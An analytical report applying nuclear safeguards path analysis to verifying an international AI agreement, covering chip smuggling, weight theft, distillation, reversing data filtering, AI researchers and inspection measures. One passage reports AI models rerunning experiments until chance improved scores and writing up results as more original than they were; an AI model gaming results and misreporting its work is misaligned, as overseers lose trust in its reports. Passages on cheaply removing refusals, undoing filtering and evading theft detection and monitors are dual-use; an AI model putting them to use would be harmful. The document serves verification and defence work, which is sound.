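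Records are weakest for the acquisitions a state would most want to hide. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China leave out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts lawful foreign purchases at over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to about 570,000. The median estimate for smuggled chips is higher than that and far more uncertain.

An agreement would need an initial inventory of chips, much like a state's initial declaration to the IAEA. If the world has 43 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and the inventory misses 1%, 430,000 would remain outside the system, enough for 43 clusters of 10,000. A state could also stockpile chips before signing without breaking any rule, and would first violate the agreement when it left them out of its declaration.

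Chips made before tracking began become a smaller share of the world's stock as sales grow. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, about 2.5-fold a year, chips made in the first year of tracking would make up about 60% of the stock by the end of that year. If the agreement also limited chip production, the untracked chips would remain a large share for longer. Their number matters more than their share, because 10,000 hidden H100s could still train a forbidden model.

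Negotiators would also have to decide how to treat chips that reached a country in breach of export controls. If declaring them led to confiscation or prosecution, owners would have good reason to hide them. An amnesty for chips declared by a set date would reward past smuggling, but it would probably bring more of these chips into the inventory.

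## Routes through stolen, downloaded or distilled models

A state that obtains a finished model can skip the 289 days on 10,000 chips that the training routes need. It could steal the weights, download a published model, or distil a stronger model into one of its own. Theft is the nearest AI counterpart to secretly importing weapons-usable uranium, which ranked first in the nuclear case study.

### Stealing the weights

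A state that copies a model's weights gets everything the developer's training produced. The copy performs as well as the original once the state has the software and chips to run it. The weights do not reveal the training methods, so the state cannot easily build the next model.

Once the state has the model, little work remains. It may want to undo the refusals that developers train into their models, which is cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Barnett puts the leading open models at about a terabyte, so copying one over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours.

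A state can probably get a model's weights most easily if the developer is in its own country, because it could order the company to hand over a copy. If the developer is abroad, the state needs an insider or a break-in, and its chances depend on the developer's security.

Scher and Thiergart, writing in November 2024, list protecting weights against theft among the measures that governments must start developing early. The leading companies have presumably improved their defences since then, but outsiders cannot easily measure how secure the weights are. Epoch AI could estimate chip smuggling from prices, sales and court cases. An unnoticed theft of weights produces none of these, so an absence of known thefts is consistent with both good security and undetected copying.

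The nuclear scoring method does not reflect this uncertainty well. Experts would probably grade theft 0 for time and cost, so even the maximum grade of 3 for difficulty would give it a weight of only 1. Theft would therefore rank near the top however good the company's security was.

The risk of losing a copy of the weights also rises with the number of places that hold them. Suppose a company runs its best model at ten data centres, and each has an independent 2% chance of losing a copy in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 18%.

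### Downloading an open-weight model

A state that downloads an open-weight model also gets a complete set of weights, usually without breaking any rule, but not those of the best model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap for each open release. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a combined index of tests to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open models in early December 2026.

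The table compares Raschka's figures with the average lag from Epoch AI, Barry's estimate for hacking ability (in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), and the results of *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 tests.

| Comparison | Source | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, at release | Raschka | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | Raschka | 64 days |
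| Amazon Ergo, the leading US open model, at release | Raschka | 175 days |
| Best open models since January 2026, on average | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, hacking ability only | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Open models on tests with public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Open models on tests with private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

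The lag is longer on private questions, perhaps because developers can train their models to do well on public ones. Analysts should therefore not rely on the shortest figures. They should also use tests of the capability that the agreement forbids, because an open model can be close to the frontier overall but well behind on one skill. Forkast, a news site, reports that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in a web browser's code, while leading US models averaged 76.2%.

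But the state can train a downloaded model further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more compute used in the later stages of training, when the model practised tasks from hundreds of fields. In Moonshot's own test of how well models exploit real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and a version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about three months after K3's weights were due to become public.

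A state that downloaded K3 in July could have attempted the same improvement, if it had enough chips and comparable methods. Analysts who graded K3 only on its abilities at release would have greatly underestimated this path. Scher and colleagues' proposed limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would apply to that improvement work, but not to the download.

### Training back what a developer removed

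Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for the version Moonshot did not release. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so a state could recover about half of the difference by downloading that model instead.

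Removing dangerous material from the training data protects a model against further training on that material better than teaching the finished model to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, or about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtering did not reduce the models' unrelated abilities.

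The protection costs little to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that anyone with suitable data could reverse O'Brien and colleagues' filtering for less than $100. They also ran an experiment on models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as language models learn patterns in text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, then trained the finished models on those proteins. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, restoring the lost ability took between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or $47 to $79 of computing. Scher and colleagues' limit on further training is at least 4,000 times that much computation.

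A newer technique makes the removal last longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also interrupted training at regular intervals with steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

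| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage grows with model size, which is encouraging, but the absolute amounts are tiny. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or half a minute on one H100. These token counts are far below O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, partly because predicting medical text is an easier target than answering expert questions about biological threats, which O'Brien and colleagues tested.

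Frontier models are much larger, so restoring a capability would take more computation. Suppose Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, also needed 300 million tokens. If every weight took part in every calculation, which gives a high estimate, the training would take 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a twentieth of the proposed limit. With the simplest method, it would need the memory of about 560 H100s, which could finish in about six hours. Kimi K3 might need more tokens than this, since Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took a larger share of the original training as models grew.

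The experiments also assume that the attacker has the removed data. A lone attacker may not, but a state with its own weapons scientists probably does. Such a state might not need to retrain the model, because O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example by a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with this kind of lookup.

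Filtering therefore protects much better against amateurs than against governments. Analysts should probably assume that removing a body of knowledge delays a state by days or weeks. A skill that a model learns through long practice, such as hacking, may be harder to restore than facts, but these experiments did not test that.

### Distilling a stronger model

With distillation, a state gets only a stronger model's answers, which it uses to train a weaker model, the student. In the and/or graph this is another "and" gate:

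restricted system = existing weights AND a stronger model's answers AND a training cluster

In distillation, the state can download the student model and train it on a small cluster. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion weights. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, each pass through them took about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the proposed limit on further training.

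Companies appear to work on a far larger scale. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of systematically distilling American models. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies wrote that Moonshot had drawn millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also argued that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training left out the cost of data obtained this way. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

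Sources disagree on how much of China's progress distillation explains. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling it the core of the companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

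The advisory is good evidence that the copying is extensive, but the amount of copied text does not show how much it improved the student models. Moonshot AI credits K3.1 Pro's gains to more practice-based training. The model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Copying only GPT's answers would be unlikely to produce that result, though answers from Claude could have helped. Each party has an interest in having its own account believed. It is safer for path analysis to assume that distillation shortens a training path but does not replace it.

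AsiaOne reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller system. These limits are less reassuring for an arms agreement than for commercial competition, because the forbidden capability might be one of the skills that distillation preserves.

Distillation also depends on continued access to the original model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports White House official Michael Kratsios' argument that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as methods for detecting and blocking distillation improve. An outsider cannot distil a model that a company uses only internally, so distilled models would usually lag behind the best ones, while a thief could take an unreleased model.

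The company that runs the stronger model is best placed to detect distillation, because every answer passes through its servers. Fox News reports that Google observed campaigns using more than 100,000 prompts to copy Gemini's reasoning abilities. Detection is harder when requests come through fake accounts and resellers that strip out identifying details. The US agencies also describe operators who switched automatically to another route when a company blocked one. Inspectors would depend on foreign companies to report suspicious customers, much as the IAEA depends on reports of refused nuclear purchases.

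### Why a stolen copy leaves no shortfall

Nuclear accounting relies on conservation. Uranium and plutonium do not appear or disappear except through physical processes that inspectors can calculate, so they can compare what a site should hold with what it does hold:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plutonium store starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 15. It should hold 105 kilograms. If inspectors measure 97, 8 kilograms are missing, which is one significant quantity.

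Suppose a site has one master copy of a model at the start of the year and one at the end, with no receipts or shipments. Its material balance is zero whether or not someone copied the file, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original intact, which is impossible with plutonium.

Sampling fails for the same reason. The formula for the invented plutonium store, rearranged to give the chance that inspectors miss a diversion, is:

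β = (1 − n/N)^d

Here n is the number of items that inspectors check, N is the total and d is the number of items the state must empty. A state that copies weights empties nothing, so d is 0 and β is 1, which means inspectors would miss the theft even if they checked every file on the site.

Inspectors who overlook a removal of plutonium in March may still find the shortfall when they count the stock in April. Copying a model file leaves no trace in the original, so someone has to notice the copying as it happens or find evidence of it elsewhere later.

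The significant quantity also has no useful counterpart for model weights. A state might divert plutonium in small amounts over several years, and inspectors might stop it before it has the significant quantity of 8 kilograms. But it needs only one complete copy of a model's weights, because it can make more copies itself.

Copying also undermines planning for one state at a time. Ten states that each wanted a significant quantity of plutonium would need 80 kilograms in total. One stolen model file could supply all ten. If one state stole the file and someone posted it online, the other nine could download it. Unless the agreement banned possession, those nine would have committed no violation for inspectors to detect.

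Analysts would therefore need to review every state's paths after a leak, not only those of the state responsible. The game-theoretic version of the method would also need to change. It gives the inspectorate a score of −1 for any missed violation, but missing a leak that supplied ten states should carry a much larger penalty than missing one secret training run.

### What inspectors can still watch

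Inspectors have no stock to count, but they can monitor how the weights are moved and used. They could start with access logs, which record each time a person or program reads the weights. However, legitimate software reads them constantly. If a company has 1,000 servers and each loads the model once a day, the log grows by 365,000 entries a year, one of which might record a theft. Inspectors would have to match the entries against declared work.

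Logs are most useful when the company wants to catch the thief. A government that has ordered the copying can also order staff to alter the records, so the inspectorate would need tamper-evident logs that its own inspectors could check.

Limits on network traffic are harder to evade. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, allowing enough for text answers but too little for hidden training spread over many sites. The limit would also slow theft. If 10,000 users at a time each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the data centre needs to send out only two megabytes a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model file would take almost six days to steal even if the thief used the whole connection, which users would notice. A thief who hid the file in 1% of the traffic would need about a year and seven months.

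The state could shorten this time by compressing the weights, with some loss of quality. It could also avoid the network, because a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors would need to control storage devices as well as cables. Seals and cameras, which the IAEA already uses, could help with both. Scher and Thiergart similarly propose monitoring a model's use by combining strong security, to keep the weights inside a data centre, with close monitoring of that data centre.

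None of this applies to an open-weight model, which a state can download anywhere. For these models and for weights that have already leaked, the main remaining control is over the hardware that runs them.

### How much a copy is worth without chips

A supporter of chip controls could reply that stolen weights are useless without chips to run them. A terabyte of weights fills the memory of 13 H100s, and a working copy would probably need about 16, or two ordinary servers. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s could hold about 625 copies, each able to handle several requests at once.

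The argument is strong for dangers that need many copies of a model but weak for those that need only a few. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would start monitoring hardware at sixteen H100s, but those fit in two servers, which inspectors have little chance of finding. In the earlier estimates, even 100 chips fit in a container with ordinary air conditioning.

A state gains less from the falling cost of running AI if it runs a stolen model than if it runs newer ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 280-fold drop in the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by only about 30% a year, so most of the saving probably came from smaller models and better software. A stolen model stays the same size, though the state could distil it into a smaller one.

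A copied model also falls further behind the frontier over time. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind a month later. Epoch AI finds that open models trail the frontier by about four months. If that gap holds, a state that steals the best public model gains only about four months over one that waits to download an equally good open model. Stealing an unreleased model would give it a longer lead.

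A model's ageing matters most when the state wants an advantage over rivals with newer models. It matters less for biological weapons, because a model that can help design one keeps that ability when a better model appears. Cyberattack falls in between, because defenders with newer models can repair more flaws, but the repairs only protect users who install them in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, an open model months behind the frontier, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

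Copied models lose value because developers keep training better ones. Many of the proposed treaties would stop that training, so a model stolen just before one took effect could stay at the frontier for years. The weights that exist when the treaty takes effect would therefore need the strongest protection.

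## Routes through data, people and research methods

Data, people and know-how are conditions on other paths rather than separate paths, because a state that had all three would still need to train or adapt a model. Most agreements would also let states acquire them, so inspectors would have no violation to detect.

Governments could change this by restricting the knowledge itself. In October 2026 China proposed a ban on exporting technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). If an AI agreement had a similar rule, passing on a method could be a violation with its own detection goal. Without such a rule, data and skill matter because they change how difficult, slow and expensive the other steps are.

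### Kinds of training data

Different stages of training need different data. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a first stage that uses general text, a middle stage that adds knowledge of a field such as medicine, and a last stage that shapes particular behaviour.

| Data | What it mainly adds | How a state could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public text and code | General knowledge, language and reasoning | Collect it from the internet |
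| Licensed or specialised data | Knowledge of one field | Buy it, use government records, or copy a company's |
| Machine-generated data | More examples and worked answers | Generate it with an open-weight model, or distil a stronger one |
| Training environments | Skills that a model learns through practice | Build them or buy them |

A training environment is a set of tasks, such as writing programs that must pass certain tests, with software that scores the model's attempts. Moonshot reworked Kimi K3.1 Pro's training software so that extra compute for practice on such tasks gave stable returns, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

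A state could probably afford to build environments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate that each of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*, their test of how well AI models plan experiments, took about 30 hours to design and implement. If an environment took as long, a thousand would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 person-years, and cost about $3.6 million at $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn use for their experts' time. It might be harder to find people who know what to put in the environments.

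### Where data is the scarce input

Experiments that remove a subject from the training data show whether more compute can make up for missing data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material and found that their largest filtered models needed about 7,000 times as much compute as unfiltered ones to predict medical text equally well. A state could hardly make up that difference with smuggled chips.

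Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in their protein models. They measured how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, using a correlation score with a maximum of 1. Enlarging the unfiltered model from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised its score on viral proteins by 0.196. The same enlargement raised the score of the filtered model, which was trained without viral data, by only 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered model gained 99% as much as the unfiltered one. However, most of the loss from filtering was in one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none, so data is not always the limiting input, even for biological tasks.

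Help with biological weapons is still the danger for which specialised data matters most. But even irreplaceable data may be easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training. They deliberately removed too much, so many of these documents were probably harmless, but related material is clearly common in the text developers use. The 300 million tokens of further training that their models resisted would fill only about 1.2 gigabytes. Unpublished laboratory results are harder to get.

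For cyberattack, practice seems to matter more than specialised text. InternetUA reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the practice environments of K3.1 Pro. On the company's hacking test, this reduced the model's improvement over its predecessor by only about a sixth. The filter may have missed some relevant material, but general programming practice probably explains much of the remaining improvement. If so, practice environments and the compute to use them are scarcer inputs than specialised text.

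The same may be true of automated AI research, because good research tasks are hard to make. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a test of AI research ability to which about 60 researchers contributed. Of the hundreds of proposals submitted, 45 have so far passed the checks. Nobody knows which data, if any, would be scarce for superintelligence.

### People who can train a frontier model

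There appears to be no authoritative count of the people who can run frontier training. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model lists about 200 contributors. If a dozen developers had teams of that size, the total would be about 2,400 people. This figure is very rough, because the largest companies employ many more researchers and only some members of any team know how to keep a training run stable on thousands of chips.

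A state would need only one team, and experienced people are available. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. A front company could recruit similar people and pay more. California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Inspectors would therefore see many job changes, nearly all of them innocent, and could not treat recruitment as strong evidence of a secret project.

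### What leaks through papers, hires and theft

A published paper describes a method but does not provide everything needed to use it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of Epoch AI describe tests involving SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. AI models that had memorised the SDPO paper, or were given its text, still could not match its results. Human specialists might have done better, but the tests suggest that an idea can be hard to carry out even when it is known. Leading companies also hold back details. Maier notes that Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro with a launch post, mostly about benchmark gains, rather than a technical report.

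Stolen documents can fill some of these gaps. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The files concerned Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. A recruit can add knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which ideas failed and the early signs of a failing run. This is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words.

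Nuclear programmes depend on it too. Renda and colleagues cite Blue Streak, a missile that Britain developed in the 1950s to carry nuclear warheads, to show that even an advanced state cannot be sure of mastering a difficult technology. Britain had capable engineers and American technical help, but it cancelled the missile as a weapon in 1960, after its cost rose and its fixed launch sites came to look vulnerable.

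AI teams can probably rebuild some tacit knowledge faster than missile engineers could, because they can test a training method on a small model within hours and learn from any failures. But faults that appear only on 10,000 chips are harder to practice fixing, so people who have managed runs of that size are especially valuable.

### Know-how as a technical capability

The IAEA keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium but not of know-how. It treats know-how as part of a state's technical capability, which is one of the IAEA's state-specific factors. Cooley and Moran explain that analysts use this factor to estimate how long each step and the whole path would take. In the scoring method, better engineers would similarly lower a step's grades for difficulty and time.

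Renda and colleagues describe three levels of capability. The AI examples in the table are new.

| State's position | AI example |
|---|---|
| It has the necessary infrastructure | A company already trains large models on its own cluster |
| It can set up the infrastructure | Experienced engineers are available, but have no cluster |
| It could become able to set it up | The country has money and graduates, but nobody who has run large-scale training |

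Inspectors can in principle prove that a state is at the first level, but the other two levels always require judgement. Renda and colleagues also separate owners of a technology from users, since an owner is more likely to be able to modify a plant. In AI, a company that trains its own models is an owner, and one that only runs downloaded models is a user.

Scientific publications help analysts judge capability, but a government can control what its scientists publish. It can also rely on well-documented processes run by industrial staff who have little reason to publish. Analysts could infer even less from a lack of publications in AI, where companies routinely keep methods secret for commercial reasons.

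The IAEA's approach suits the skills of an AI workforce, which affect many steps and cannot be counted like chips. It suits written methods less well, because stealing one can immediately reduce the number of chips a state needs. Analysts should therefore keep written methods as a separate node in the graph and include unwritten skill in the grade of each step.

AI systems that do research complicate this division, because a state can obtain some of the skill by renting or downloading a model.

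### Two tests of AI researchers

In TasteVal, the model being tested describes experiments in words, and a second AI model writes the code and runs the experiments on a single H100. The researcher, human or AI, has 40 hours of chip time to score as high as possible on a task, such as selecting training data. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard.

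Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as that standard, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

If this result carried over to a state's secret project, six months of experiments led by good experts would take about 2.6 months with Opus 5.5 on the same hardware. The state might not need many programmers either. When an older model, Opus 4.8, both led the experiments and wrote the code, it performed about as well as it had with a separate coder.

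But the tasks were unusually tidy, since each had a fast, reliable score and none required choosing a problem worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of another model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard. The human experts had seen the rule, so the lower figure understates the model's efficiency relative to theirs. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

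Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published parts, and none contained an invented component. The human submissions contained none either, so the tasks may have offered little reason to invent anything.

Owen and Bye at Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique without internet access. They compared the results with SDPO, a human-developed method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement.

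Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were. Researchers had to check everything, which a state short of experts would struggle to do. Such a state could waste months of chip time on a method that did not work.

The two tests used different models and measured different abilities, so their results are compatible. TasteVal suggests that a state with few experts can get good results from known techniques if it can score those results automatically. Epoch AI's test suggests that the same state should not expect AI to reinvent a leading developer's secret methods. The state would still have to steal them, hire people who know them or wait for someone to publish them.

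### Where AI researchers help most

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems look for ways to reduce measurable faults in trained models, such as deception. The systems' best methods beat those of 28 experienced people who had up to eight hours each. A state could try the same approach on any ability it can test automatically, including a dangerous one.

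Training a model from scratch seems harder to automate. RSI Bench measures how much of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score a model closes on each task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average of 13 models, at 29.7%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about the first stage of training. The best possible score is a theoretical limit that may be out of reach, so these figures do not show how the models compare with people. The difference between stages still suggests that AI systems doing research would help a state more with improving a downloaded model than with training its own.

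Models also struggle with open-ended work. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a Princeton project in which agents tried to answer the research questions of unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed the engineering, but the authors rejected their work. Models are weaker than people at judging research plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of safety proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

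### Changing the grades

The next table applies these findings to a hypothetical state with money and ordinary programmers but no experienced AI researchers. Each cell lists grades for difficulty, time and cost, followed by their mean. A lower grade means the step is more attractive.

| Step | Without AI researchers | With AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a downloaded model with published methods | 2, 2, 1 (1.67) | 1, 1, 1 (1.00) |
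| Train a large model from the beginning with published methods | 3, 2, 3 (2.67) | 2, 2, 3 (2.33) |
| Invent methods as good as a leading developer's | 3, 3, 3 (3.00) | 3, 3, 2 (2.67) |

The grades are illustrative, but the uneven changes follow from the tests. AI researchers shorten the first step most, so paths through open-weight models become more attractive relative to training a new model. A single higher grade for the state's "AI expertise" would hide this shift.

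Analysts could make such judgements more consistent by dividing research into smaller tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks, each with a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. An inspectorate could update these ratings every few months and regrade only the steps that depend on tasks whose ratings have changed.

The grades also depend on which models the state can use. A foreign supplier can cut off access. In June 2026 a US export-control directive was keeping Fable 5 from the public, as Buntz reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026). Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a state has downloaded, but it may be worse at research. If research efficiency doubles every three months and open models trail closed ones by four months, the best open model would be about 0.9 times as efficient as the human standard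 when the best closed model is 2.3 times as efficient. With a nine-month lag, the open model would be about 0.3 times as efficient.

Using AI systems as researchers could also make a secret project harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, and both depend on people who know about the violation. If each member of a project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 200 people does so is 87%. If AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people remain, that chance falls to 18%.

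Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that violates an international agreement. In 2024 they thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the models of the time. Refusals might restrain a company's own staff or a customer using a hosted model, but a state that had downloaded the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

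## Turning ranked paths into inspections

After ranking a state's paths, analysts write a technical objective for each step and look for measures that could meet it. The IAEA can choose among inspections, accounting, seals and information analysis, all of which it has used for decades. An AI inspectorate would have to plan partly around measures that are still unfinished.

### Objectives and measures for each step

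The table's pairing of AI steps with objectives is new, but the measures come from published proposals. The last column draws mainly on judgements in Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Step | Technical objective | Measures | Access required | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse a declared cluster | Detect undeclared training at a declared site | Compute accounting, network taps, power sensors | Continuous, inside the data centre | Inspectors and cameras now; taps and sensors need development |
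| Divert declared chips | Detect missing chips | Counts, cameras | Regular visits | Ready |
| Smuggle chips | Detect undeclared imports | Customs and payment records, chip location registry | Records from suppliers and other governments | Records now; remote location checks need more secure chips |
| Make chips in secret | Detect undeclared production | Factory inspections, production tracking | Chip factories and packaging plants | Possible now, but slow to set up |
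| Equip a hidden site | Detect undeclared data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, intelligence | None for satellites; power companies' help for records | Good above about 10 MW, weak below |
| Steal weights | Detect unauthorised copying | Limits on network traffic, access logs | Continuous, inside the data centre | Traffic limits need minor changes to existing technology |
| Improve a downloaded model | Detect undeclared further training | Searches for small clusters, interviews, whistleblowers | Staff and suspected sites | Programmes could start soon; effect unknown |
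| Distil a stronger model | Detect large-scale copying of answers | Reports of suspicious customers | Foreign companies' cooperation | In use by some companies |
| Obtain secret methods | Detect the transfer | Interviews, monitoring where researchers work | Staff and employers | Little tested |

The last three objectives apply only if the agreement forbids those steps. The table has no row for downloading an open-weight model, because few agreements would forbid it.

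### Whose cooperation each measure needs

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by the consent they require. Five don't need the suspected state's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections, of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and need the state's permission. The last two, chip location tracking and automatic reports of forbidden use, need rules on how manufacturers build chips.

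Several of these methods have precedents. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks foreign buyers of American arms before and after delivery. Whistleblowers who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch led US regulators to a $415 million settlement and received $83 million in awards. The US government wanted to hear from those whistleblowers, but a government that had ordered a violation could stop its staff from contacting inspectors. *Verification methods* therefore suggests regular interviews in person, which again require access.

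Scher and Thiergart find that giving inspectors access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in. Checking chips' locations remotely, by timing how quickly each chip answers several servers, would be less intrusive, but it only works if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor, which would sit beside an AI chip, in less than two years. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), an essay on a proposed agreement between the United States and China, still says the technology for monitoring data centres is one to two years away. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on people on site at first.

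### Accounting for declared chips

Baker and colleagues start from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. To check correctness, inspectors verify that a company produced its models as it claims and that the models have the properties the rules require. To check completeness, they verify that known data centres have done no unreported work and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

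For these checks the paper proposes six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance alone:

- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that a trusted device can compare it with the declared work
- sensors that measure power use, for example, to estimate the total work done, while inspectors repeat samples of the declared jobs
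- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until research makes substantial progress. The other three need less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

In accounting for computing, as for plutonium at a large reprocessing plant, a small percentage error can hide a significant amount. A site the size of Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, provides 36 million chip-hours a day. If inspectors could not explain 1% of that, 360,000 chip-hours a day would be unaccounted for. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours, so the unexplained computing would be enough for one in a little over six months. At a site with 10,000 chips and the same 1% error, it would take about 80 years.

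Power sensors might also show what kind of work the chips are doing, though Scher and Thiergart doubted this would work against a state trying to disguise a training run. More recently, Kimpson and others found that the rhythm of a data centre's power use distinguishes training from the ordinary running of models, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). Parshall reports that the difference is also detectable further up the grid. These findings are encouraging, but Scher and Thiergart's doubt about deliberate disguise may still stand.

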